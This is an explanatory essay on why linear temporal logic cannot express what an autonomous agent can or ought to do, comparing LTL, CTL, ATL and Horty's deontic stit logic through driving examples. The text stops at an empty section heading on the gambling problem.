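# Why deontic logics can separate what an agent should do from what it can do, and why linear temporal logic cannot

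## What do "does", "can" and "should" say about an agent?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how things change over time. Each formula is true or false of a single infinite sequence of states. Engineers use LTL to specify how a program, robot or car must behave, and to check by computer whether a design behaves that way. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from the Greek *déon*, which *Deontic Logic* (Hilpinen and McNamara, 2012) translates as "what is binding" or "proper". Philosophers developed it with morality and law in mind. Computer scientists have since applied it to autonomous machines, because anyone who specifies a machine that works among people has to state both what the machine does and what it should do, whether or not it does it.

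### Four statements about a lane change

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, begin with four sentences about a self-driving car:

- The car will eventually change lanes.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes.
- The car can change lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

The first sentence is about what happens, so it is true even if the car slides across the line on a slippery patch and did nothing to bring the change about. The second is about agency, and is true only if the car itself ensures the change. The third is about ability, which the car may have without ever changing lanes. The fourth is about obligation, which the car may fail to meet. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas hold that no two of these are equivalent a priori, and that a logic for autonomous systems should have operators that distinguish them.

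Even when two sentences are not equivalent, one may follow from the other. An example shows which of the four sentences follow from which. Mia has borrowed a friend's car and promised to have it back by noon. The four sentences become "the car is back by noon", "Mia sees to it that the car is back by noon", "Mia can get it back by noon" and "Mia ought to get it back by noon". Which of these are true depends on what happens that morning.

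| The morning | Car is back | Mia sees to it | Mia can | Mia ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia has lost the key; the friend's brother happens to pass with the spare and drives the car home | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mia has the key and plenty of time, and stays on the sofa | no | no | yes | yes |
| The engine fails and no help is near | no | no | no | yes |
| The friend rings to say that evening is fine; Mia brings the car back at noon anyway | yes | yes | yes | no |

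There are twelve possible inferences from one of the four sentences to another, and these mornings give counterexamples to ten of them. The other two hold, and both start from "sees to it". If Mia sees to it that the car is back, then the car is back, and she was able to get it back. Since neither inference holds in reverse, no two of the sentences are equivalent.

One of the ten refutations is open to dispute. It needs Mia to have an obligation that she cannot meet, as on the mornings of the lost key and the dead engine, and some people will say that her obligation lapses once she has no way to meet it. Ordinary debts suggest otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* describes a man who owes ten dollars tonight and has just gambled away his last dime. He still owes the money, even though he cannot pay it. In most deontic logics, however, Mia has no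 obligation that she cannot meet, because the principle that "ought" implies "can" holds in them. If we accept that principle, nine refutations remain, including every one that separates what Mia does from what she ought to do.

### Paths, and what LTL formulas are true of

The usual model of a machine in this field is a transition system. It has states, one of which is the initial state, and arrows from each state to one or more possible successors. It also has a set of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts such as "the car is in the left lane". Each state's label lists the atomic propositions that are true in it. A path, or history, represents one complete course of events as an infinite sequence of states that starts in the initial state and follows the arrows.

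A simple example has two states, R and L. In R the car is in the right lane, and arrows lead back to R and to L. In L the car is in the left lane, and the only arrow leads back to L. The atomic proposition *left* is true in L and false in R. This system has infinitely many paths. On one path the car stays in R forever, and on every other path it spends a finite number of steps in R and then stays in L forever.

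LTL has atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→), and a handful of temporal operators. Let π be the path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and let πₖ be what remains of π after its first k states. The truth conditions are then:

- an atomic proposition p is true of π when p is true in s₀;
- ¬φ is true of π when φ is not, and the other connectives work as usual;
- Xφ ("next φ") is true of π when φ is true of π₁;
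- Fφ ("eventually φ") is true of π when φ is true of πₖ for some k ≥ 0;
- Gφ ("always φ") is true of π when φ is true of πₖ for every k ≥ 0;
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true of π when ψ is true of πₖ for some k ≥ 0 and φ is true of πⱼ for every j < k.

Since k may be zero, F *left* is true now if *left* is true now. The operators also nest. If *signal* is a second atomic proposition, the formula G(*signal* → F *left*) is true of a path when every signal is accompanied or followed by a move into the left lane.

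A whole system satisfies a formula when the formula is true of every path that starts in its initial state. A system can therefore satisfy neither a formula nor its negation, even though one of the two is true of any single path. In the two-state system, for example, F *left* is true of the path R, R, L, L, … and false of the path on which the car stays in R, so the system satisfies neither F *left* nor ¬F *left*.

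In LTL, "eventually p" means that p will happen, not just that it could, although the same symbol is also used for "possibly". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". In alethic logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, □p means that p is true in every accessible world, and ◇p that p is true in at least one. LTL has the same form, but its accessible worlds are the moments of a single path from now on, and every one of those moments arrives. If a traveller will eventually reach Rome, she gets there, but if it is only possible for her to reach Rome, she may never do so.

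The 2020 paper classifies "the car will eventually change lanes" as a statement about possibility. The longer journal version, *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), reclassifies it as a statement about necessity. The second label fits if the sentence is about the whole system, because the car then changes lanes on every path. If the sentence is about a single path, neither label fits, and the simplest reading is that it states what happens on that path.

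Possibility also depends on paths the car does not take. On the path where the car stays in R forever, F *left* is false at every step, even though an arrow to L is always available. Expressing that possibility requires an operator meaning "there is a path from here on which …", which branching-time logics such as CTL have. Even this operator does not express ability, because the car might follow that path only by sliding on ice. An agent is able to bring about a result only if some action or strategy available to it guarantees that result.

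### Obligation and acceptable worlds

Deontic logicians write Op for "it is obligatory that p" and Pp for "it is permissible that p". Either notion yields the other, and prohibition as well:

- p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory: Pp is ¬O¬p;
- p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: O¬p.

Hilpinen and McNamara find these equivalences in the work of fourteenth-century philosophers, who treated obligation as analogous to necessity and permission as analogous to possibility. Leibniz drew the same parallel when he defined the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do and the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do.

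Symbolic deontic logic became an active field with a paper that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally had made an attempt in 1926, but in his system "p ought to be the case" turned out to be equivalent to "p is the case". Von Wright's first system had a different limitation, as the supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Its operators applied to names of kinds of act, as in "attending is obligatory", so its grammar did not allow the formula Op ∧ ¬p ("p is obligatory and p is not the case"), which describes a broken obligation. Other logicians soon applied the operators to whole sentences, which allowed the formula, and von Wright adopted the change.

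Out of this work came Standard Deontic Logic (SDL), the field's benchmark system. To ordinary propositional logic it adds two axioms and a rule, here in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) has them:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq): if a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is too, so is its "then" part;
- Op → ¬O¬p: if p is obligatory, its negation is not;
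- if p is a theorem, so is Op.

Given the definition of permission, the second axiom amounts to Op → Pp, which says that whatever is obligatory is permissible. This rules out any situation in which an agent is obliged both to do something and not to do it. Logicians who believe that such dilemmas occur have built systems without the axiom. The rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Few logicians defend it strongly, and they keep it mainly because it places SDL in a well-understood family of modal logics.

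The semantics uses possible worlds. Each world i has a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory at i holds. Op is true at i when p is true in all the acceptable worlds, Pp is true when p is true in at least one of them, and p is forbidden when it is true in none. The axiom that whatever is obligatory is permissible follows because the set is never empty, so if p is true in all the acceptable worlds, it is true in at least one.

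The semantics does not require the world i to be acceptable from its own standpoint. On the morning that Mia spends on the sofa, the car is not back by noon in the actual world, but it is in every acceptable world. So "it is obligatory that the car is back" and "the car is not back" are both true at the actual world. They don't contradict each other, because the first depends on the acceptable worlds and the second on the actual one.

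Alethic necessity leaves no room for an agent to break a norm. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, renders the norm that a car should stop at the stop sign as "in all accessible worlds, the car stops". No accessible world then contains a car that runs the sign, so the norm cannot be broken. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas make the same argument against using □ for "ought". In alethic logic □p implies p, and the same holds in LTL, where "always p" includes p now. A broken obligation, □p ∧ ¬p, is therefore a contradiction. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a car that broke an obligation would receive every instruction at once, including both to brake and to accelerate.

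The argument is sound, but it rules out only the translation of "ought" as "always". LTL contains infinitely many other formulas, and ruling them all out requires a proof about the whole language.

SDL also has counterintuitive consequences. Whenever p cannot hold without q, Op implies Oq. Hilpinen and McNamara restate for "ought" a counterexample that the medieval theologian Stephen Langton gave to the corresponding principle about willing. A man can visit his sick father only if the father is sick, so if he ought to visit his sick father, it ought to be that the father is sick. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) gives a similar example for permission, in which it follows in SDL that if a child may eat an apple, the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol.

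SDL also has no agents, a gap that matters more for machines. The formula for "It ought to be that the car is back by noon" is the same whether returning the car is Mia's job or the friend's brother's. SDL can therefore separate "is" from "should", but it cannot express what an agent sees to or is able to do. Expressing these requires actions to choose from, which stit logics (from "sees to it that") add.

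### Agents that learn from reward

Many of the agents that people now want to place under obligations are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and rewards, which are numbers the agent receives, for instance on entering a state. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state.

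A car is in one of three states: behind a slow lorry (Behind), past it on open road (Clear), or broken down at the roadside (Shoulder). In Behind, the car has two actions, staying and pulling out. If it stays, it remains in Behind for certain. If it pulls out, it reaches Clear with probability 0.9 and Shoulder with probability 0.1. In Clear and Shoulder, its only action is to remain in the same state. The car receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in Behind, 3 for each that ends in Clear, and 0 for each that ends in Shoulder.

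The car has one decision to make, so there are two policies. Under "stay" the car earns 1 per step. Under "pull out" its expected reward at every step is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Pulling out is the optimal policy, and a learning algorithm that works properly will find it.

The lane-change statements have counterparts in this model. If the car's policy is to stay, what it does is a single path, Behind forever, on which "eventually Clear" is false. No action guarantees Clear, but the car can ensure at most a 90 per cent chance of reaching it. The car should pull out, because the rewards favour doing so.

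Suppose, though, that the road has a solid centre line and the law forbids overtaking. The numbers in the MDP do not change, so pulling out is still optimal. The duty read off the rewards then conflicts with the legal duty, and the car's actual behaviour may match either or neither. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) raises the worry that whoever chooses a utility function implicitly builds values into it, and that in a large model nobody can recover those values by looking at the numbers. Its example is a vehicle with a hidden permission to endanger others to protect its passengers. Other drivers who do not know about the permission cannot tell whether they are safe near the vehicle.

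Erasing the probabilities, rewards and action names from an MDP leaves a transition system. For the three-state car, this system has a path that remains in Behind, paths that end in Clear and paths that end in Shoulder. An LTL formula is true or false of a single path. A path does not record the action the car did not take, or which action was better, unless a designer adds that information to the state labels.

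### Two claims about LTL

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want a logic whose operators and rules of inference reflect the differences between their four statements. They write that "Alethic logics like LTL cannot do so." They are claiming both that LTL, the temporal logic engineers mostly use, is alethic and that alethic logics cannot reflect these differences.

The first claim, about "should", is that LTL is inadequate for distinguishing what is the case (how the agent behaves) from what should be the case (how it would behave if it met its obligations). The claim is about what people can express in LTL, so LTL could still be useful to someone who already knows what the obligations are. In a dissertation on reinforcement learning and norms, Neufeld accepts that LTL has limits as a logic for normative reasoning but gives a method for turning the constraints of certain normative systems into LTL specifications.

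The second claim concerns "can". A proof that LTL lacks "should" would not settle whether it has "can", because a language may have either notion without the other. CTL has an operator for possibility but none for obligation, while SDL has an operator for obligation but does not represent what an agent is able to do.

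## Why can linear temporal logic express neither "can" nor "should"?

LTL cannot express "can", because a system satisfies a formula only if the formula is true of every path. If we remove some of a system's paths, it still satisfies every formula it satisfied before, but the agent may have lost an option. LTL cannot express "should" either, because changing which path is best, while leaving the paths themselves unchanged, does not change which formulas the system satisfies.

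### Deleting a path

Take again the two-state system, in which the car can stay in the right lane (R) or move for good to the left lane (L). The left lane is reachable, because at least one path leads to it. Suppose that LTL had a formula for this, REACH, which a system satisfies exactly when at least one of its paths reaches a state where *left* is true. The supposition leads to a contradiction in four steps:

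1. The two-state system satisfies REACH, because the path R, L, L, … reaches the left lane.
2. REACH must therefore be true of every path in the system, including R, R, R, …, on which the car never changes lanes.
3. Delete L and the arrow that leads to it. The only path left is R, R, R, …, and REACH is still true of it, because the path itself has not changed. So the smaller system satisfies REACH too.
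4. No path in the smaller system reaches the left lane, so it does not satisfy REACH.

Emerson and Halpern give this proof, with the same pair of systems, in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (1986). It uses only the fact that if every path of a small system is also a path of a large one, the small system satisfies every LTL formula that the large one satisfies. LTL therefore cannot express any property that a system can lose when paths are removed. Longer formulas don't help, and neither do sets of formulas, even infinite ones, because every formula that held before the removal still holds after it.

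The idea goes back to Lamport's *“Sometime” is Sometimes “Not Never”* (1980), which compared linear and branching time for reasoning about programs. Lamport's models were sets of runs, with no arrows to generate them. His larger model contained a run that moves to the target at once and a run that never moves, but no run that waits one step and then moves. Emerson and Halpern accepted that his theorem followed from his definitions, but objected that real programs do not behave like this. A program's current state determines what it can do next, so a program that can move now can also wait and then move. Their version of the proof therefore uses systems built from arrows.

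When engineers fix an agent's policy, they remove paths from the model. Under the policy "stay", the car behind the slow lorry has only one path left. Any LTL formula that was true of all the car's paths before is still true, so an engineer can prove a safety property once for all policies. But the model no longer includes the option of pulling out, even though the car on the road still has it. Lamport observed that the linear and branching readings of a formula coincide in a deterministic system, where each state has at most one successor. In such a system, the only future that can happen is the one that does. To find out what a trained agent could have done, we therefore need the model from before the policy fixed the agent's actions.

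### What a failed check reveals

Engineers do use LTL to find out what is reachable. They run a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula. To find out whether the car can reach the left lane, they test the formula G ¬*left*, "the car is never in the left lane". The path R, L, L, … in the two-state system is a counterexample, which proves that the left lane is reachable.

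This information comes from the failure of the check, and no LTL formula expresses that failure. The check of G ¬*left* fails if even one path reaches the left lane, but the negation, ¬G ¬*left*, is equivalent to F *left*, which the system satisfies only if every path does. Emerson and Halpern say that LTL is therefore not closed under negation when we use it to make claims about whole systems. They consider it a serious disadvantage that the language cannot express that a property fails on some execution of a program.

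The failure of a check is not a formula, so it cannot be part of a longer formula. Many requirements on robots put a possibility inside an "always", as in "It is always possible to return to the depot". The same pair of systems shows that LTL cannot express such requirements. In the two-state system it is always possible to reach the left lane, since the car is either already there or has an arrow leading there. After the deletion it is never possible. An engineer with a finite system could still get the answer by restarting the system in each reachable state and checking "never at the depot" from there. If every check fails, it is always possible to return. But this procedure uses LTL only for the individual checks. The "always" comes from repeating the check in every reachable state, and the "possible" comes from the check failing.

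Emerson and Halpern give an example of a specification that must express possibility, which LTL cannot do. Several processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, and each process serves a keyboard. A process may wait forever because nobody types anything, or it may receive a character, after which it must request the resource. A correct program allows both. The natural LTL specification is that each process either waits forever or eventually makes a request. However, a program whose processes always make a request, whether or not anyone has typed, also satisfies it, because the second alternative is true of every path. To exclude that program, the specification must require the existence of a path on which the process waits forever.

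### Early and late choice

A complete list of a system's paths shows what is reachable from the start. But an LTL formula depends only on the labels along each path, and a list of those labels alone does not determine what the agent can do later.

Consider two versions of a motorway junction where the road divides into a northern and a southern branch:

- **Late choice.** The car drives from Start to Approach. From Approach, arrows lead to North and to South.
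- **Early choice.** From Start, arrows lead to Approach₁ and Approach₂, two lanes with a barrier between them. The only arrow from Approach₁ leads to North, and the only arrow from Approach₂ leads to South.

In both versions the car stays on whichever branch it reaches. The atomic proposition *approach* is true in all three approach states, *north* in North and *south* in South. The trace of a path is the sequence of labels along it. Both versions have the same two traces. Each trace begins with an empty label, followed by *approach*. One then continues with *north* forever and the other with *south* forever.

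Since the traces are the same, the two versions satisfy the same LTL formulas. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) uses this property of LTL to check a complicated system through a finite one with the same traces. The property is a drawback for describing an agent's options, because LTL cannot distinguish two cars whose options differ. After its first step, the late-choice car can still take either branch, while the early-choice car can take only one. If a passenger now says "go north", the late-choice car can always comply, but the early-choice car cannot if it is in the southern lane.

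Computer scientists who study concurrent processes have long treated such pairs as different. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) has a similar example, a device that takes in an item of data and delivers it through one of two output ports. One version chooses the port only after taking in the item, and another system has the same traces but is not bisimilar to it, which is a stricter kind of equivalence. Two systems are bisimilar when we can pair up their states so that the initial states are paired, paired states have the same labels, and each step from either state in a pair matches a step from the other, with the resulting states also paired. The two junctions are not bisimilar, because we would have to pair Approach with Approach₁ or Approach₂, and neither has arrows to both branches.

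Adding a trap can also leave the set of traces unchanged. Suppose the two-state lane system gains a third state, R′, in which the car is in the right lane beside a solid barrier. One arrow leads from R to R′, and the only arrow from R′ leads back to R′. A path that enters R′ has the same trace as one on which the car stays in R instead, so the system has no new traces, and every LTL check from the initial state gives the same result as before. But the car can no longer reach the left lane once it enters R′, whereas in the old system it always could. The engineer's procedure finds the trap only because it restarts the system in R′.

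### LTL against CTL

The branching-time logic CTL adds two path quantifiers. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". In CTL each quantifier comes immediately before a temporal operator, and the formulas are true or false of states instead of paths. The statements that LTL lacked are now short:

- EF *left*: the left lane is reachable.
- AG EF *left*: it is always possible to reach the left lane.
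- AX(EX *north* ∧ EX *south*): after the next step, whichever it is, both branches will be open.

The last formula is true at Start in the late-choice junction and false at Start in the early-choice one.

LTL can also express some properties that CTL cannot. The LTL formula FG p means that from some point on p is true forever. Its closest counterpart in CTL is AF AG p, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose that at each step a cruising car may either keep cruising or brake, and that after braking for one step it stands still forever. Let p be "the car is not braking". The car brakes at most once on every path, so FG p is true of every path. But on the path where it cruises forever, braking is still possible at every step, so AG p is never true on that path and AF AG p is false. Lamport proved that FG p has no equivalent in his branching-time logic, which was weaker than CTL, and Emerson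 and Halpern proved that it has none in CTL. They also proved that CTL with an added operator for "infinitely often" still cannot express another LTL property, that on every path p is eventually true two steps in a row.

The logic CTL*, which Emerson and Halpern used for these comparisons, includes both languages. It allows A or E in front of any LTL formula and lets us combine and nest the results. An LTL formula φ, used as a claim about a system, becomes Aφ in CTL*. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines LTL as the part of CTL* whose formulas have a single A in front of a formula about paths.

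Lamport thought linear time was better for concurrent programs, and did not regard its limits as a defect. A concurrent program has many possible runs, but only one of them happens, and the program's correctness often depends on fair scheduling. In his linear-time logic, but not in his branching-time one, he could express the fairness condition that no process may be infinitely often ready to run yet never get a turn. He also denied that a more expressive logic is always better, because he thought a logic should hide irrelevant detail. Emerson and Halpern agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, where the aim is to show that something holds on all its runs, but thought branching time necessary when a specification must guarantee that alternatives exist.

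Like Lamport's concurrent program, an agent with a choice follows only one of its possible courses of events. The others don't matter for many safety checks, but we need them to determine whether the agent had an alternative.

### From possibility to ability

The quantifier E does not distinguish a path the agent can bring about from one that depends on someone else. Suppose our car is in the right lane and another driver is in the left. At each step, the car either holds its lane or tries to merge, and the other driver either yields or blocks. On a busy road, the car gets into the left lane only if it tries to merge and the other driver yields. On an open road, the car gets in whenever it tries. On both roads, the car stays in the left lane once it gets there.

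Without the actions, the busy road and the open road both reduce to the familiar two-state system, so they satisfy the same CTL* formulas, including EF *left*. But the car is able to change lanes only on the open road, in the sense that it has a strategy that guarantees the result. On the busy road, the other driver can block it forever.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which makes the distinction. Its models specify each agent's actions and the state that results from each combination of actions. A strategy is a rule that fixes an agent's action after any finite course of events. In place of A and E, ATL has a quantifier ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for each group of agents C. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is true when the members of C have strategies that guarantee p will eventually be true, whatever the other agents do.

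| Formula | Meaning | Busy road | Open road |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF *left* | Some path leads to the left lane | true | true |
| ⟨⟨car⟩⟩F *left* | The car can ensure that it gets there | false | true |
| ⟨⟨car, driver⟩⟩F *left* | The two together can ensure it | true | true |
| ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩G ¬*left* | The other driver can keep the car out forever | true | false |

CTL's two path quantifiers express what the largest and smallest groups of agents can ensure. All the agents together determine the whole course of events, so they can ensure anything that happens on some path. An empty group has no actions to choose, so it can ensure only what happens on every path.

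We can treat chance as one more agent, whose moves nobody controls. The car behind the lorry then has no strategy that guarantees open road. Saying only whether the car has such a strategy leaves out its 90 per cent chance of reaching open road, so logics for Markov decision processes add operators for probability. Stit logics also express ability, and they have an operator for what the agent's current action guarantees.

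### Swapping the values

ATL can express what will happen, what may happen and what an agent can ensure. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas observe that it has no obligation operator. A pair of models shows that no combination of its other operators can express obligation either.

A delivery van arrives at the late-choice junction and can take either branch. On Monday its parcel is for a town in the north, so the history in which the van goes north has value 10 and the one in which it goes south has value 0. If an agent ought to ensure whatever all its best available actions guarantee, the van ought to go north on Monday. On Tuesday the parcel is for a town in the south and the values are swapped, so the van ought to go south. The states, arrows, actions and labels are the same on both days.

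Suppose that some formula expressed "the van ought to go north", so that it was true in exactly the models where the van has that obligation. It would be true in Monday's model and false in Tuesday's. But every formula of LTL, CTL* and ATL has the same truth value in both models, as we can confirm by going through the truth conditions:

- The truth of an atomic proposition depends on the labels.
- The truth of "not", "and" and the other connectives depends on the truth of their parts.
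- The temporal operators depend on the order of states along a path.
- A and E depend on which paths the arrows allow.
- ATL's quantifiers depend on which actions the agents have and where these lead.

None of these conditions depends on the value of a history, so no combination of the operators can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Adding operators for probability does not change this, because the transition probabilities are also the same on both days.

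The argument doesn't depend on the supposition about best actions. Suppose a council bans traffic from the northern branch at midnight, and "ought" means what the council's rules require. If the model has no label for the ban, the obligation changes but every formula keeps its truth value.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives an example of an agent with two actions. One has an expected value of 7.5 and guarantees a result B. The other leads to a second choice, where the best option gives a history worth 7 in which a different result, A, is true. The agent's best strategy is to take the first action, so it ought to ensure B. If the history worth 7 is instead worth 10, and the tree of choices, the probabilities and the labels stay the same, the best strategy runs through that history and the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure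 A.

The value-swap argument assumes that the labels do not already record value or violation. If a designer adds an atomic proposition *violation*, true on the southern branch on Monday and on the northern branch on Tuesday, the two models have different labels. The formula G ¬*violation* is then true of exactly the paths on which the van does what it ought to do. A theorem of Neufeld and colleagues concerns LTL formulas that pick out the paths that comply with a set of norms. But to add the right labels, the designer must already know, from a source other than the formula, which branch the van ought to take.

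Labelling places only with their values does not let LTL express "should". Suppose North is labelled *worth 10*, South is labelled *worth 0*, and an LTL formula over these labels expresses "the van ought to go north". When both branches are open, the van ought to go north, so the formula is true of both paths. If the northern branch is then closed, the formula is still true of the southern path, so it still implies that the van ought to go north, even though south is now the only available course. Whether a path is best depends on the alternatives, so deleting a path can change which one is best. Once the values are in the labels, CTL can make the comparison, at least in this small example, with the formula EF *worth 10* ∧ AG(*worth 10* → *north*), which means that a place worth 10 is reachable and that every such place is in the north.

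### Reading "always" as "ought"

The simplest translation of "ought" into LTL is "always", and the parcel van also shows why this fails. Let p be "the van is not on the southern branch". On Monday the van ought to see to it that p is always true, and on Tuesday it ought not to. But G p ("always p") is true of the northern path and false of the southern path on both days. It describes what the van does if it goes north, but does not specify whether going north is a delivery or a mistake.

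Reading "ought" as G also makes a broken obligation a contradiction, because G p implies p. "May p" means that there is no obligation that not p, so under this reading it becomes ¬G¬p, which in linear time is equivalent to F p. Permission for the van to overtake therefore becomes a prediction that it will overtake.

Lamport's title refers to the equivalence of "not never" and "sometime" in linear time. In a later note on the paper, Lamport gives the example that to deny that it always rains is to say that it eventually stops. This works for rain, but it produces contradictions when applied to permissions. A driver on an empty motorway may stay in the right lane forever, and may also stay in the left lane forever. Under the translation, these permissions become FG *right* and FG *left*, which cannot both be true on any path because she would eventually have to settle in each lane for good.

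Translating "ought" as AG in the branching-time logic CTL also fails, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas include CTL among the logics that are unsuitable on their own for reasoning about norms. AG p implies p, just as G p does, so the agent still cannot break an obligation. "May p" becomes ¬AG¬p, which is equivalent to EF p, the formula for "p is reachable". A car would therefore have permission to run a red light whenever there was a path on which it did.

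## How does a deontic logic of action keep the three apart?

Standard Deontic Logic (SDL) has an operator for "should" but none for ability, so it cannot separate what an agent should do from what it can do. Stig Kanger came closer by defining obligation in terms of necessity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his system has operators for necessity (□) and possibility (◇), and a constant d, which means that all normative demands are met. "It ought to be that p" is short for □(d → p), so p ought to be the case when it is true in every possible world that meets all the demands. The axiom ◇d ensures that at least one such world exists. In this system, p can be possible without being obligatory, and obligatory without being true. But possibility is not the same as ability, as the busy road showed, and Kanger's system cannot express the difference because it has no agents.

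The philosopher John Horty combined obligation with a logic of agency in a 2001 book. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopted his logic, under the name Dominance Act Utilitarianism, because it represents necessity, agency, ability and obligation separately.

### Moments, histories and actions

Horty's models are trees of moments. If two moments come before a third, one of them comes before the other, so every moment has a single past but may have several futures. A history is a complete branch of the tree, and H_m is the set of histories that pass through a moment m. Because the future is still open at m, a statement about the future is true or false only relative to m and a history h in H_m, written m/h.

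An action is also the set of histories that can still happen once the agent has taken it. The actions available to an agent at m divide H_m into sets that do not overlap, so each history belongs to exactly one action. If an action contains several histories, which one happens depends on chance or other agents. Two histories that separate only after m belong to the same action at m, because the agent cannot yet choose between them.

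The last component is the value function, which assigns a number to each history. When an agent acts alone, one action is at least as good as another if every history in the first has at least as high a value as every history in the second. It is strictly better if the second is not also at least as good as the first. An action is optimal if no available action is strictly better.

An action guarantees A when A is true on every history in it. For an agent α, the operators are then:

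- [α cstit: A], "α sees to it that A", is true at m/h when the action that contains h guarantees A.
- [α dstit: A], the deliberative form, is true at m/h when [α cstit: A] is true there and A is false on at least one history through m.
- ∃[α cstit: A], "α can ensure A", is true at m when at least one of α's actions guarantees A.
- ⊙[α cstit: A], "α ought to see to it that A", is true at m when every optimal action guarantees A.

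The "c" in "cstit" stands for Brian Chellas, who introduced a similar operator.

### A worked example

A car is driving in the right lane. Ahead of it a van has broken down, and the van's driver is standing beside it. The car can change lanes, brake or squeeze past the van without leaving its lane. Each action leaves two histories open:

| History | Action | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
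| h₁ | change lanes | The car passes the van in the left lane | 10 |
| h₂ | change lanes | The same, and a driver behind sounds the horn | 8 |
| h₃ | brake | The car stops behind the van | 5 |
| h₄ | brake | The car hits ice and slides into the left lane | 3 |
| h₅ | squeeze past | The car passes close to the van's driver | 1 |
| h₆ | squeeze past | The same, and the car breaks the van's mirror | 0 |

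Changing lanes is the only optimal action, because its worse history is worth 8 and no history in the other two actions is worth more than 5. Let L be "the car gets into the left lane". The operators then have these values:

| | h₁, h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅, h₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L is true | yes | no | yes | no |
| The car sees to it that L | yes | no | no | no |
| The car can ensure L | yes | yes | yes | yes |
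| The car ought to see to it that L | yes | yes | yes | yes |

On h₃ the car breaks an obligation it could have met. On h₄ the car ends up in the left lane but does not see to it that it gets there, because the same action could have left it behind the van.

The car also has an ability it should not use. Let C be "the car passes close to the van's driver". Squeezing past guarantees C, so the car can ensure it. Changing lanes guarantees that C is false, so the car ought to see to it that C is false. On h₅ and h₆ the car sees to it that C anyway.

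The first two rows of the table vary from history to history, but the last two, "can" and "ought", do not. They depend on all the actions available at the moment, so no LTL formula can express either one. As with the parcel van in the previous section, changing only the values can change what the car ought to do, but not what it can do.

The deliberative operator excludes results that nobody could have prevented. The statement "a van has broken down" is true on all six histories, so each of the car's actions guarantees it. By the first definition, the car sees to it that the van has broken down, whatever the car does. The deliberative definition avoids this by also requiring that the statement be false on at least one history.

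As in SDL, permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so α may see to it that A unless α ought to see to it that A is false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe this as α being able to ensure A without violating any obligation, but the definition is weaker than that. It requires only that some optimal action leave A possible. In the example, changing lanes leaves it possible that the driver behind will sound the horn, so the car may see to it that the horn sounds, even though none of its actions guarantees this.

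### Refraining

An operator for agency also lets us describe what an agent refrains from doing. Let φ be "two other cars collide". We write "agent α refrains from causing the collision" as [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]], which means that α deliberatively sees to it that α does not deliberatively see to it that φ. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is provably equivalent to doing.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the theorem to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car. But a car that brakes repeatedly may lead the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. RSS does not require a car to refrain from facilitating such accidents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate them, because not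 refraining is the same as doing. Their conclusion holds only for accidents that the car's action guarantees. Repeated braking usually just makes a collision more likely, and in stit logic an agent does not see to a result that still might not happen.

### When other agents choose too

Most agents act at the same time as others. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), a set of lecture notes on Horty's logic, gives the example of a student who can study or slack while an administrator picks a strict or a lenient examiner. Suppose studying is worth 6 with the strict examiner and 9 with the lenient one, and slacking is worth 2 and 7. Whichever examiner the administrator picks, the student does better by studying, even though studying for the strict examiner (6) is worse than slacking for the lenient one (7).

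Horty therefore compares actions case by case, where each case is a combination of choices by all the other agents. One action weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every case. It strictly dominates the other if it is also better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it. Studying is then the student's only optimal action, so the student ought to study. With no other agents, there is only one case, and the definition reduces to the comparison in the car example.

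Reasoning by cases is safe only if the agent's action does not influence which case occurs. Ruhr University Bochum repeats an example of Horty's in which studying is worth 4 to a student who passes and 0 to one who fails, while slacking is worth 6 and 2. Slacking is better whether the student passes or fails, but this is a bad argument for slacking because studying makes a pass more likely. Horty's definition does not support the argument, because its cases are other agents' choices, which stit theory requires to be independent of the agent's own.

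The definition also does not require the student to study. Slacking can turn out better than studying (6 against 0) or worse (2 against 4), so neither action dominates and both are optimal. To favour studying, we would have to use the probabilities of passing to compare expected values, which Horty's logic does not do.

### The gambling problem

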